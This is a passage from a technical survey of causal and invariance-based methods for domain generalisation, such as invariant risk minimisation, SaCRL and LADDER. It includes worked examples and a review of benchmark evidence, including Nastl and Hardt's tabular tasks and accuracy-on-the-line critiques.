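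The proof compares the invariant predictor with any predictor that uses other features. For every possible target domain, there is another in which the stable features and the label have the same joint distribution, but the remaining features are pure noise. The invariant predictor has the same error in both domains. The other predictor cannot do better than it in the second domain, because the remaining features don't help there, so its worst-case error is at least as high. The same argument works for error rates if the invariant classifier always picks the more probable label given the stable features.

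In the running example, the theorem favours h2, which uses only the ten causes and has an error of 20% in every target. The theorem allows the mechanism of Z to change in any way, and h3, which outputs Z, could then always be wrong. The diagram assumes that this mechanism stays fixed, and under that assumption h3 has a worst-case risk of 10%. So h2 is the better choice for someone who knows only that the ten causes have a stable relation to the label, and h3 is better for someone who also trusts the diagram about Z.

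An invariant predictor also does not always have the lowest average error. Suppose Y has mean 0 and variance 1, and the only feature is Z = γY + noise, where the noise has variance 1 and γ differs between domains. Two sources have γ = 0.5 and γ = 1.5. The invariant predictor ignores Z and predicts 0, so its squared error is 1 in every domain. Pooling the sources gives the prediction 0.44 × Z. If γ has mean 1 and variance v among future targets, the pooled predictor's expected error is about 0.51 + 0.20v. This is below 1 unless v is at least 2.5, which is ten times the variance of γ between the two sources. But for a target with γ = −1, the pooled predictor's error is 2.28.

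Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved a related result for models in which the label also has stable causes. If γ is random with mean zero, the invariant predictor on average does at least as well as pooling. If the mean is not zero, this is certain only when γ varies enough. In 2021, Christiansen and colleagues extended the worst-case analysis to nonlinear models with hidden variables and found that the causal predictor is again optimal for only some kinds of shift.

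### Using every stable feature can be worse

Liu and colleagues show that using all the features with stable mechanisms can increase the worst-case risk, even if the developer knows which mechanisms are stable. Their setting has no confounders, and the label's own mechanism is stable.

Researchers have studied predictors that treat each changeable feature as if someone had set its value from outside. Such a predictor uses the feature's effects on other variables but does not use the value itself as evidence about the label. This makes sense if the relationship between the value and the label may differ between hospitals.

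Their counterexample gives 994 for a quantity that is at most 1, so its numbers can't be right, but a simple case confirms the claim. Suppose 20% of patients are ill. A hospital can give each patient a thorough test, which is right 80% of the time, or a quick test, whose result is a coin flip. Doctors may consider the patient's condition when choosing the test, and each hospital has its own policy. The choice of test is the changeable feature and the result is the stable one.

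A predictor that uses the result gives a patient a 50% probability of illness after a positive thorough test, 5.9% after a negative one and 20% after a quick test. A simpler predictor always gives 20%. Their squared errors depend on the hospital's policy:

| Who gets the thorough test | Predictor with the result | Always 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Everybody | 0.118 | 0.160 |
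| Only ill patients | 0.107 | 0.160 |
| Only healthy patients | 0.170 | 0.160 |

In the last hospital, a quick test means that the patient is ill, but the predictor gives these patients a 20% probability of illness. It does worse there than a predictor that ignores the result. No predictor can guarantee an error below 0.160, because neither feature is informative in a hospital that gives nobody the thorough test.

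Liu and colleagues also prove that using all the stable features is optimal if the label has no arrow into anything downstream of the changeable features it directly affects. The example doesn't meet this condition, because illness affects the result both directly and through the choice of test, which is a changeable feature.

When it fails, one can compare the worst cases of different feature sets. The paper proves that a worst case always occurs when each changeable feature is a fixed function of its direct causes. For the choice of test, there are four such functions, one for each row of the table. For larger problems, the paper's method searches over these functions with a neural network, which may miss the true maximum. The method also learns from the source data which mechanisms change, so it still depends on the assumption that no others will change in the target.

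### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing sets of features doesn't suit images, because a single pixel has no stable meaning. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in 2019 to learn a suitable representation instead. It looks for a representation Φ and a classifier w that

minimise Σ_i R_i(w∘Φ), such that w has the lowest possible risk on Φ in every source i.

This condition is hard to enforce, because checking it means solving a separate training problem for each source. The practical version lets Φ output the prediction score itself, fixes w at the number 1, and adds a penalty:

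minimise Σ_i [R_i(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_i(w × Φ) at w = 1)²].

The slope is zero if making all the scores slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the risk in that source. If larger scores would reduce the risk in one hospital and smaller scores would reduce it in another, the penalty is positive. A larger λ gives the penalty more weight relative to the ordinary risk.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) showed that, in a linear model with normally distributed features, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) may need more source domains than there are unstable features. With too few domains, some combination of unstable features can look stable.

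Two laboratory values are enough to see why. Suppose half the patients are ill in every hospital and each value has variance 1. The table gives the averages for ill patients, and healthy patients have the same averages with the opposite sign. The classifier adds the two values and predicts illness if the sum is positive:

| | First value, ill patients | Second value, ill patients | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
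| Source 1 | 2 | 0 | 7.9% |
| Source 2 | 0 | 2 | 7.9% |
| Target A | 2 | −2 | 50% |
| Target B | −2 | 0 | 92.1% |

Neither value has a stable relation to illness, but their sum has the same relation to it in both sources, so IRM would accept the sum. Invariant causal prediction tests the values separately and as a pair, but not their sum, so it would reject all the options and return nothing. A third source in which ill patients average 1 and 0 would reveal the problem, because the sum would then have an error of 24%. With these three sources, no weighted sum of the two values looks stable.

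This example also violates r-faithfulness, the assumption that no relation is stable merely because changes cancel out. That assumption is stronger than it sounds if a method can search all possible representations. For any two sources of this kind with different averages, some weighted sum has the same relation to illness in both, and that sum is informative unless the two pairs of averages are proportional.

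Nonlinear representations make the problem worse. When illness is equally common in every source and the features are continuous, a theorem by Lyapunov implies that adding sources generally doesn't solve it. With any number of sources, some region of the unstable features will contain slightly more than half of the ill patients and slightly less than half of the healthy ones, and these shares will be the same in every source. Being in this region then looks like a weak but stable sign of illness.

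Rosenfeld and colleagues found a different failure in nonlinear models. They constructed a classifier that nearly matches the ideal invariant one on the source data and has a tiny penalty, but behaves like an ordinary pooled classifier in target domains that differ enough from the sources. For example, a classifier might ignore a laboratory value within the range seen in the sources but rely on it outside that range, and source data would hardly ever show this.

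Having too few source domains does not explain every failure of IRM. With the coloured digits, colour is the only unstable feature, so the two source domains would be enough in the linear model. IRM's classifier still had a higher worst-case error than one trained on greyscale images.

### Learned structures and changing rules

Recent methods try to relax the choice of one fixed invariance. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, point out that different causal structures call for different ones. Their method, SaCRL, considers three:

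- If the label causes the features, the representation should have the same distribution in every domain given the label.
- If the features cause the label, the label should have the same distribution given the representation.
- If a hidden variable affects both the label and some of its effects, the representation itself should have the same distribution in every domain.

SaCRL measures how badly a representation violates each invariance during training, and gradually puts more weight on the invariance that is easiest to satisfy without losing predictive information. The idea is that enforcing the wrong invariance makes the representation discard useful information. For example, if the features cause the label and their distribution changes between hospitals, enforcing the invariance for the opposite direction, in which the label causes the features, can remove the features needed to predict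 the label.

Behnam and Wang claim guarantees for finding the right structure and for performance in new domains, assuming that one of the three structures is correct and that the sources vary enough to tell the three apart. They also assume that differences between domains act through hidden variables and do not directly change how the label relates to the features, as a new grading scale would.

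Even with the right structure, the method could choose the wrong representation. The sum of the two laboratory values satisfies all three invariances in both source domains, so the source data give no reason to reject it.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, drop the requirement of a single stable relation. Their method, LADDER, trains a separate classifier for each source and learns a summary of the domain's style, such as the lighting and background in photographs. In a new domain, it uses unlabelled images to find the sources with the most similar style and averages their classifiers, giving closer matches more weight. For a wildlife camera in a cloudy forest, for instance, it would rely mainly on classifiers from other forests.

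This needs unlabelled target data, but only when the classifier is used. It also assumes smoothness instead of stability, meaning that domains with similar styles have similar relations between content and label. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the sources and the target are independent draws from the same population of domains. They then prove that the method's excess risk goes to zero as the numbers of sources, cases per source and unlabelled target cases all grow at suitable rates.

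The number of sources can be a serious limit. One term in their bound on the error of the averaged classifier's parameters is proportional to (K/E)^(1/d), where E is the number of sources, K is the number of similar sources that the method averages, and d is the number of dimensions in which styles vary. With K fixed and d = 5, halving this term takes 32 times as many sources.

The smoothness assumption fails for the two clinics with grey patches on half their scans, where a patch was evidence of a lesion at only one clinic. If their scans otherwise look alike, the clinics have the same style, so LADDER would use the same weights and make the same predictions in both.

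## How do causal predictors and bounds perform on real data?

Most experiments on real data test whether a predictor that uses causal features has a lower error in a new domain than an ordinary predictor. They do not test whether the error in a new domain stays within a bound computed beforehand from source data and causal assumptions. A bound can be correct even when the causal predictor has the higher error. For example, if a causal predictor has an error of 20% in every domain, a 20% bound on its error is correct, even if an ordinary predictor has an error of 12% in the only domain tested.

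### Sixteen tasks with tabular data

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt compared causal and ordinary predictors on 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each data set divides naturally into domains. In the income task, the domains are US regions, and the test domain is New England. In the unemployment task, the domains are levels of education, and the test domain is people without a high school diploma.

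Nastl and Hardt used published research and a medical practitioner's advice to sort the features:

- A *causal* feature almost certainly affects the label, and it is hard to argue that the label affects the feature.
- The *arguably causal* features include all the causal ones, plus those whose effect on the label is plausible but uncertain and those that the label may also affect.
- An *anti-causal* feature is almost certainly an effect of the label, and the reverse is hard to argue.

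For diabetes, the causal features are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because people with diabetes often change what they eat and may gain weight from insulin. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal. The causal sets are small:

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
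| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

The main results come from about 42,000 trained models, including boosted decision trees, neural networks and methods designed for domain shift. In all 16 tasks, models using all features had the highest accuracy, within error bars, in both the source domains and the new one. Models using the arguably causal features also did better than those using only the causal features in all 16 tasks. In seven tasks, models using only the causal features did little more than predict the more common label.

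Five tasks had anti-causal features, which are effects of the label. Adding these to the causal features raised accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks, but classifiers that used only the anti-causal features did extremely badly there in two.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen*, give accuracies for the same three kinds of feature set. In each cell, the first figure is the accuracy in the source domains and the second is the accuracy in new ones:

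| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 81.2%, 69.9% | 84.8%, 76.7% | 85.2%, 77.0% |
| Neural network | 80.5%, 69.7% | 81.9%, 73.8% | 83.6%, 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 80.9%, 69.6% | 83.8%, 73.5% | 78.4%, 72.3% |
| IRM | 67.9%, 61.2% | 68.2%, 63.0% | 71.2%, 64.9% |

In new domains, models using all features do three to seven points better than models using only the causal ones. With the neural network and group DRO, the arguably causal features do slightly better than all features, but the slides give no data set or error bars for these figures, so the differences could be chance. The evidence that the causal sets are too small is stronger than the evidence that every further feature helps.

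Methods that learn causal structure from data did no better. In the eight tasks with at least two source domains, IRM and four related methods never improved on ordinary training with the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned features in only one of six tasks. The PC algorithm, which infers a causal diagram from the independences in the data, found causes in four of 14 tasks. For unemployment, it classified the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause, though this is more plausibly an effect.

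Nastl and Hardt also checked whether a few mistakes in how they sorted the features could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time and tried 500 random feature sets per task. Smaller sets beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. In that task, accuracy in the new domain rose when they dropped the feature for the skill the question tests, although that skill surely affects the answer.

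### Why did the causal features do worse?

Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theory, but they doubt that data like theirs meet its assumptions. One assumption is that the features include all the label's direct causes, but four features are unlikely to cover every cause of diabetes.

Reddy and colleagues blame hidden confounders whose distribution differs between domains. Features that do not affect the label can then improve predictions by acting as proxies for the confounder. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the only hidden cause is exposure to dust at work, which raises the probability of a lung disease from 10% to 70%. The records omit exposure but include whether each person has a safety badge, which matches exposure 95% of the time and has no effect on health. In this example, 20% of people were exposed in the source domain and 60% in the target domain.

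| Rule | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| Call everyone healthy | 22% | 46% |
| Predict disease for people with a badge | 17.6% | 24.8% |

A predictor restricted to recorded causes has no features here, so it has to use the first rule. The share of ill people rises from 22% to 46% overall, but only from 60% to 68% among people with a badge and from 11% to 14% among the others. The relation between badge and disease therefore changes somewhat, but far less than the overall disease rate.

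The choice of domains may also violate the assumption that the label's mechanism is the same in every domain. Schooling probably affects a person's chance of unemployment, so when the domains are levels of education, the mechanism may differ between them even if the records contain every other cause.

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) question how Nastl and Hardt sorted features into causal and non-causal. They examined three tasks in which the causal features had performed much worse than the alternatives. In the income task, Nastl and Hardt classed place of birth and race as causal, but the relation of these features to income changed a lot between domains. Many non-causal features across the tasks had almost the same relation to the label in every domain. They conclude that either the sorting is wrong or there are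 unmeasured confounders.

Their evidence considers each feature separately, so it does not rule out a third explanation, that a single cause may have an unstable relation to the label simply because the other causes vary. In the running example, any nine of the ten causes had a different relation to the label in each source, even though the label's mechanism was the same in both.

Machlanski and colleagues also simulate a label y = ax + s·(b·r) + noise, with s = 1 in the source and either 1 or −1 in the target. They call x causal and r non-causal, but r appears in the equation for y, so by the usual definition it is a cause too. Suppose r is a single feature, a = b = 1, and x, r and the noise are independent with variance 1. A regression on both features, fitted to source data, then has a squared error of 1 in the target if s stays the same and 5 if it reverses, while a regression on x alone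 has an error of 2 either way. The simulation therefore shows the benefit of dropping a feature whose effect reverses, rather than of keeping only causes.

### How large does the shift have to be?

An ordinary predictor can rely on unstable features and still win if they change only a little. Kostin and colleagues give an example where we can calculate how much change it takes. The label is Y = X1 + X2 + noise, and its two effects, X3 and X4, each equal Y plus noise. Every noise term has variance 1, and so do X1 and X2. In the target, the mechanisms of X1, X2 and X3 each add a constant t, while that of X4 stays the same. The squared errors of four predictors trained on the source are:

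| Features used | Formula | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| X1, X2 and X4 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X1 and X2, the causes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X1 only | 2 + t² | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 11.00 |

The predictor that uses only the causes does better than the one that uses all four features only when the shift t exceeds about 2.45 standard deviations of the noise. A benchmark with smaller shifts would favour the four-feature predictor over the causes, even though its error has no upper limit. Adding the stable effect X4 to both causes gives a predictor that does better than the four-feature one once t exceeds about 1.22.

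The row for X1 shows what can happen when a developer learns the causes from too few sources. If only the mechanism of X1 differs between two sources, invariant causal prediction returns X1 alone. The predictor that uses only X1 is the worst of the four at every shift, because X2 also changes in the target but not between the sources.

Nastl and Hardt's results are consistent with the minimax theory, which compares the highest errors over many possible targets. Each of their tasks has one new domain, and nothing suggests that it is the worst one. An average over domains can also hide the worst case. Suppose colour agrees with the label for 90%, 80% and 10% of the coloured digits in three domains. A rule that uses only colour then has a median accuracy of 80% and an average of 60%, but is right only 10% of the time in the third domain. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI);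 From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) includes such a test, in which baseline methods did well in the first two domains and badly in the third. The gap became much smaller when the training data also included a domain with reversed colours.

The drop in accuracy between domains also doesn't show whether the relation between features and label is stable. Under covariate shift, accuracy can fall sharply even though that relation hasn't changed. A model that always predicts "survives" loses almost no accuracy if death rates are similar in both domains. Hospital mortality was the only task where models using causal features clearly had the smaller drop, and they achieved it by predicting the more common label.

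Nastl and Hardt suggest why classifiers that use all features work so well. They argue that if the domains are positive reweightings of one another, the classifier with the lowest error in one domain also has the lowest error in the others. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, which is covariate shift given all the features. If the weights also depend on the label, the best prediction for a given case can differ between domains.

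### Image benchmarks and pretrained models

Experiments with images had already given a similar result. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a testbed that runs nine baseline methods under the same conditions on seven data sets. They found that ordinary training on the pooled source data, when carefully implemented, matched the best published results. They also argued that a domain generalisation method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose among trained models, which is difficult without target data.

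In June 2026, Kostin and colleagues wrote that ordinary training still frequently outperforms invariance methods on realistic benchmarks. One reason they give is that the available source domains are usually not enough to identify which features are invariant. The other is that a predictor restricted to invariant features may perform poorly in a particular target domain.

Newer methods can do better when given more information. Jiang and colleagues report that LADDER improved accuracy on satellite images and wildlife photographs, but it also uses unlabelled target images, so its results are not directly comparable with those of methods that use no target data.

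Pretrained models make these tests harder to interpret. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) warns that pretrained weights can leak information about the test domain. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) notes that older test sets contained image styles missing from the training data, whereas data collected from the whole web cover many of those styles. For example, a model trained on millions of drawings may recognise drawings well without being any better at unfamiliar styles. Its score would then be weak evidence of how well it would classify scans from a newly released machine.

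### Can these benchmarks show a causal advantage?

Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that models with higher accuracy in the source domain usually have higher accuracy in the target domain. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line" because the models lie close to a line on a plot of target accuracy against source accuracy. If the pattern held for every shift, a developer could simply choose the model with the best source accuracy.

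Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the pattern reveals a fault in the benchmarks. Robustness benchmarks are supposed to penalise models that exploit spurious correlations, by which they mean unstable shortcuts. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that labels any animal on green grass a cow. If models that exploit everything in the source data also do best in the new domain, that domain cannot contain a shift that makes the shortcuts harmful.

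The example with four features shows the same thing. At t = 1, the predictors rank in the same order by error in the target as in the source, so a benchmark with that shift would suggest that only source error matters. At t = 3, the predictor with the lowest source error does worse in the target than the two invariant predictors, so only a benchmark with this larger shift could show an advantage to predicting from the causes.

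This argument explains why a benchmark may fail to show a causal advantage, but it does not show that harmful shifts are common. If researchers discard every data set in which source accuracy predicts target accuracy, they keep the ones where ordinary training is most likely to fail. Those data sets are suitable for testing protection against such failures, but a hospital cannot use them to estimate how likely a failure is. Nastl and Hardt ask proponents of causal methods to provide real data sets where the methods succeed.

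They do name some candidates, such as predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals and predicting hospital deaths after a change of record system. In the pneumonia case, a hospital might give patients with asthma such intensive care that they die less often than other pneumonia patients. A model trained there would treat asthma as a sign of low risk, which would be dangerous for patients at home. They also point to promising results on photographs of wild animals.

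A harmful shift can also be present in a benchmark but hidden by an average. Suppose a shortcut helps in 90% of test cases and misleads in the other 10%:

| Classifier | Ordinary cases | Misleading cases | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the shortcut | 95% | 20% | 87.5% |
| Ignores the shortcut | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The classifier with the shortcut performs better overall, but it would perform worse in any clinic where more than 13.3% of cases are misleading. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, look for such cases in widely used benchmarks. Their method, OODSelect, finds subsets of the test data on which better source accuracy no longer goes with better target accuracy.

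The existence of such subsets is weak evidence by itself. If two models are right 90% and 80% of the time, with independent errors, only the better model is right in 18% of cases. Removing those cases leaves 82% of the data, on which the better model is right 88% of the time and the worse one 98%. So even a subset this large can reverse the order when neither model uses a shortcut. This kind of reversal is less likely in a search over many models at once. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also describe their subsets as semantically coherent, meaning the cases have something recognisable in common. Coherence matters more than a subset's size, because a hospital can only prepare for a kind of case that it can describe.

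### A few labelled target cases

Causal knowledge might be more useful when combined with a few labelled cases from the target domain. Kostin and colleagues study this for linear regression with squared error. In their setting, a developer has plenty of source data, n labelled target cases and a list of feature sets that may be invariant. The developer trains one predictor on the source data for each feature set, then uses the target cases to help choose among the predictors.

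Whether this works depends on the margins, which are the differences in target risk between the best candidate and the others. With enough source data and a limited shift in the features, margins of about

log(number of candidates) / n

are sufficient to match the best candidate, provided that its own risk is close enough to the lowest that any linear predictor could reach in the target. The logarithm makes long lists affordable: going from eight candidates to 512 only triples the required margin. Simply picking the candidate with the lowest error on the target cases may need a margin of about the square root of this quantity. With 512 candidates and 100 target cases, that is 0.25 instead of 0.06, ignoring constants.

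Their procedure splits the target cases into two halves:

1. Fit a regression on the first half alone, and keep only the candidates whose predictions are close to it. If none are, return this regression.
2. On the second half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average and drop those whose predictions are far from it.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more candidates drop out, then return the average. If a round would drop every candidate, return the closest one.

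Because of step 1, even if all the candidates are bad, the guaranteed error is no worse, up to a constant factor, than that of using target data alone. When one candidate is very good and the margins are large, the procedure needs a number of target cases roughly proportional to the number of features d. Fitting a new regression to within an error ε of the best takes about d/ε cases, or a hundred times as many when ε = 0.01.

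Kostin and colleagues also prove a limit for two candidates with a margin Δ. If n is below some constant divided by Δ, then for every method there is a problem of this kind where its excess error is at least Δ/8 with a fixed positive probability, even with unlimited source data. They describe this limit as matching their result for longer lists, but they prove it only for two candidates and leave open whether the logarithm is necessary.

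In the example with four features, the margin between the full predictor and the best invariant one is 0.83 at t = 3 and 0.08 at t = 1.5. Telling them apart therefore takes about ten times as many labels at the smaller shift, though the loss from choosing the wrong one is also only a tenth as large. In simulations, the procedure used the full predictor at small shifts and switched to the invariant one at large shifts. At medium shifts, four target cases were too few to remove the bad candidates, and eight worked noticeably better.

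Kostin and colleagues ran these simulations with three lists of feature sets: one from the true diagram, one from invariance between two sources, and one with every possible set. At large shifts all three reached an error of 0.5, so a few labels made up for having no causal knowledge. The diagram helped most at medium shifts with four labels, where longer lists did worse.

The procedure was also tested on two real systems. The first is a light tunnel, a laboratory device with sensors in which researchers can change one part at a time. Three settings served as sources and another as the target, and the results are averages over 50 runs. The second is a set of gene-expression measurements, used to predict the activity of one gene from nine others. The sources were ordinary cells and three sets of cells in which researchers had intervened, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

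Kostin and colleagues present both experiments as support for their theory. In the gene data, however, no feature set passed the invariance tests, which they attribute to the many unobserved variables in the system. They therefore had to use all 512 possible sets as candidates, so the gene experiment tests how well target labels can guide the choice of a feature set, not whether causal knowledge helps.

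### Does a bound hold in a new domain?

The comparisons above report errors in new domains but do not check them against a bound calculated in advance. The sepsis study by Subbaswamy and colleagues came closer to doing this, although its worst-case estimate relied on the second hospital's testing rate. The coloured-digit experiment gives no evidence about real domains, because its designers knew the causal diagram.

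Testing a bound directly requires labelled target cases, and a small sample can miss a violation. Suppose a developer claims that the error is at most 12% and checks 100 cases. If the true error is exactly 12%, the classifier will make 18 or more mistakes about one time in twenty, so fewer than 18 would not be strong evidence against the bound. If the true error is 15%, which violates the bound, the classifier will make 18 or more mistakes only about a quarter of the time.

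Showing that a method's bounds are reliable also requires many domains. A bound that held in all of 16 randomly drawn domains could still fail in up to 17% of domains, at 95% confidence. Lowering that figure to 5% would require 59 domains without a failure. A very loose bound, like the 95.75% in the vaccination example, would pass such a test easily, so a useful test also has to measure how far the bounds lie above the actual errors.

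Benchmarks with labelled target data allow a sharper test of the assumption behind a bound. In the diabetes task, for example, one could measure the causal predictor's source error for each combination of its four features, then average these error rates, weighted by how common each combination is in the target domain. This average would equal the target error if diabetes had the same distribution given those features in both domains. Suppose the average is 14%, but the predictor is wrong on 21% of 10,000 target cases. The standard error is only 0.4 points, so the assumption must be false, and any bound that relies on it is unjustified. If the two figures agreed, the target error would be what the causal assumption implies, even if a predictor with all 25 features was more accurate.
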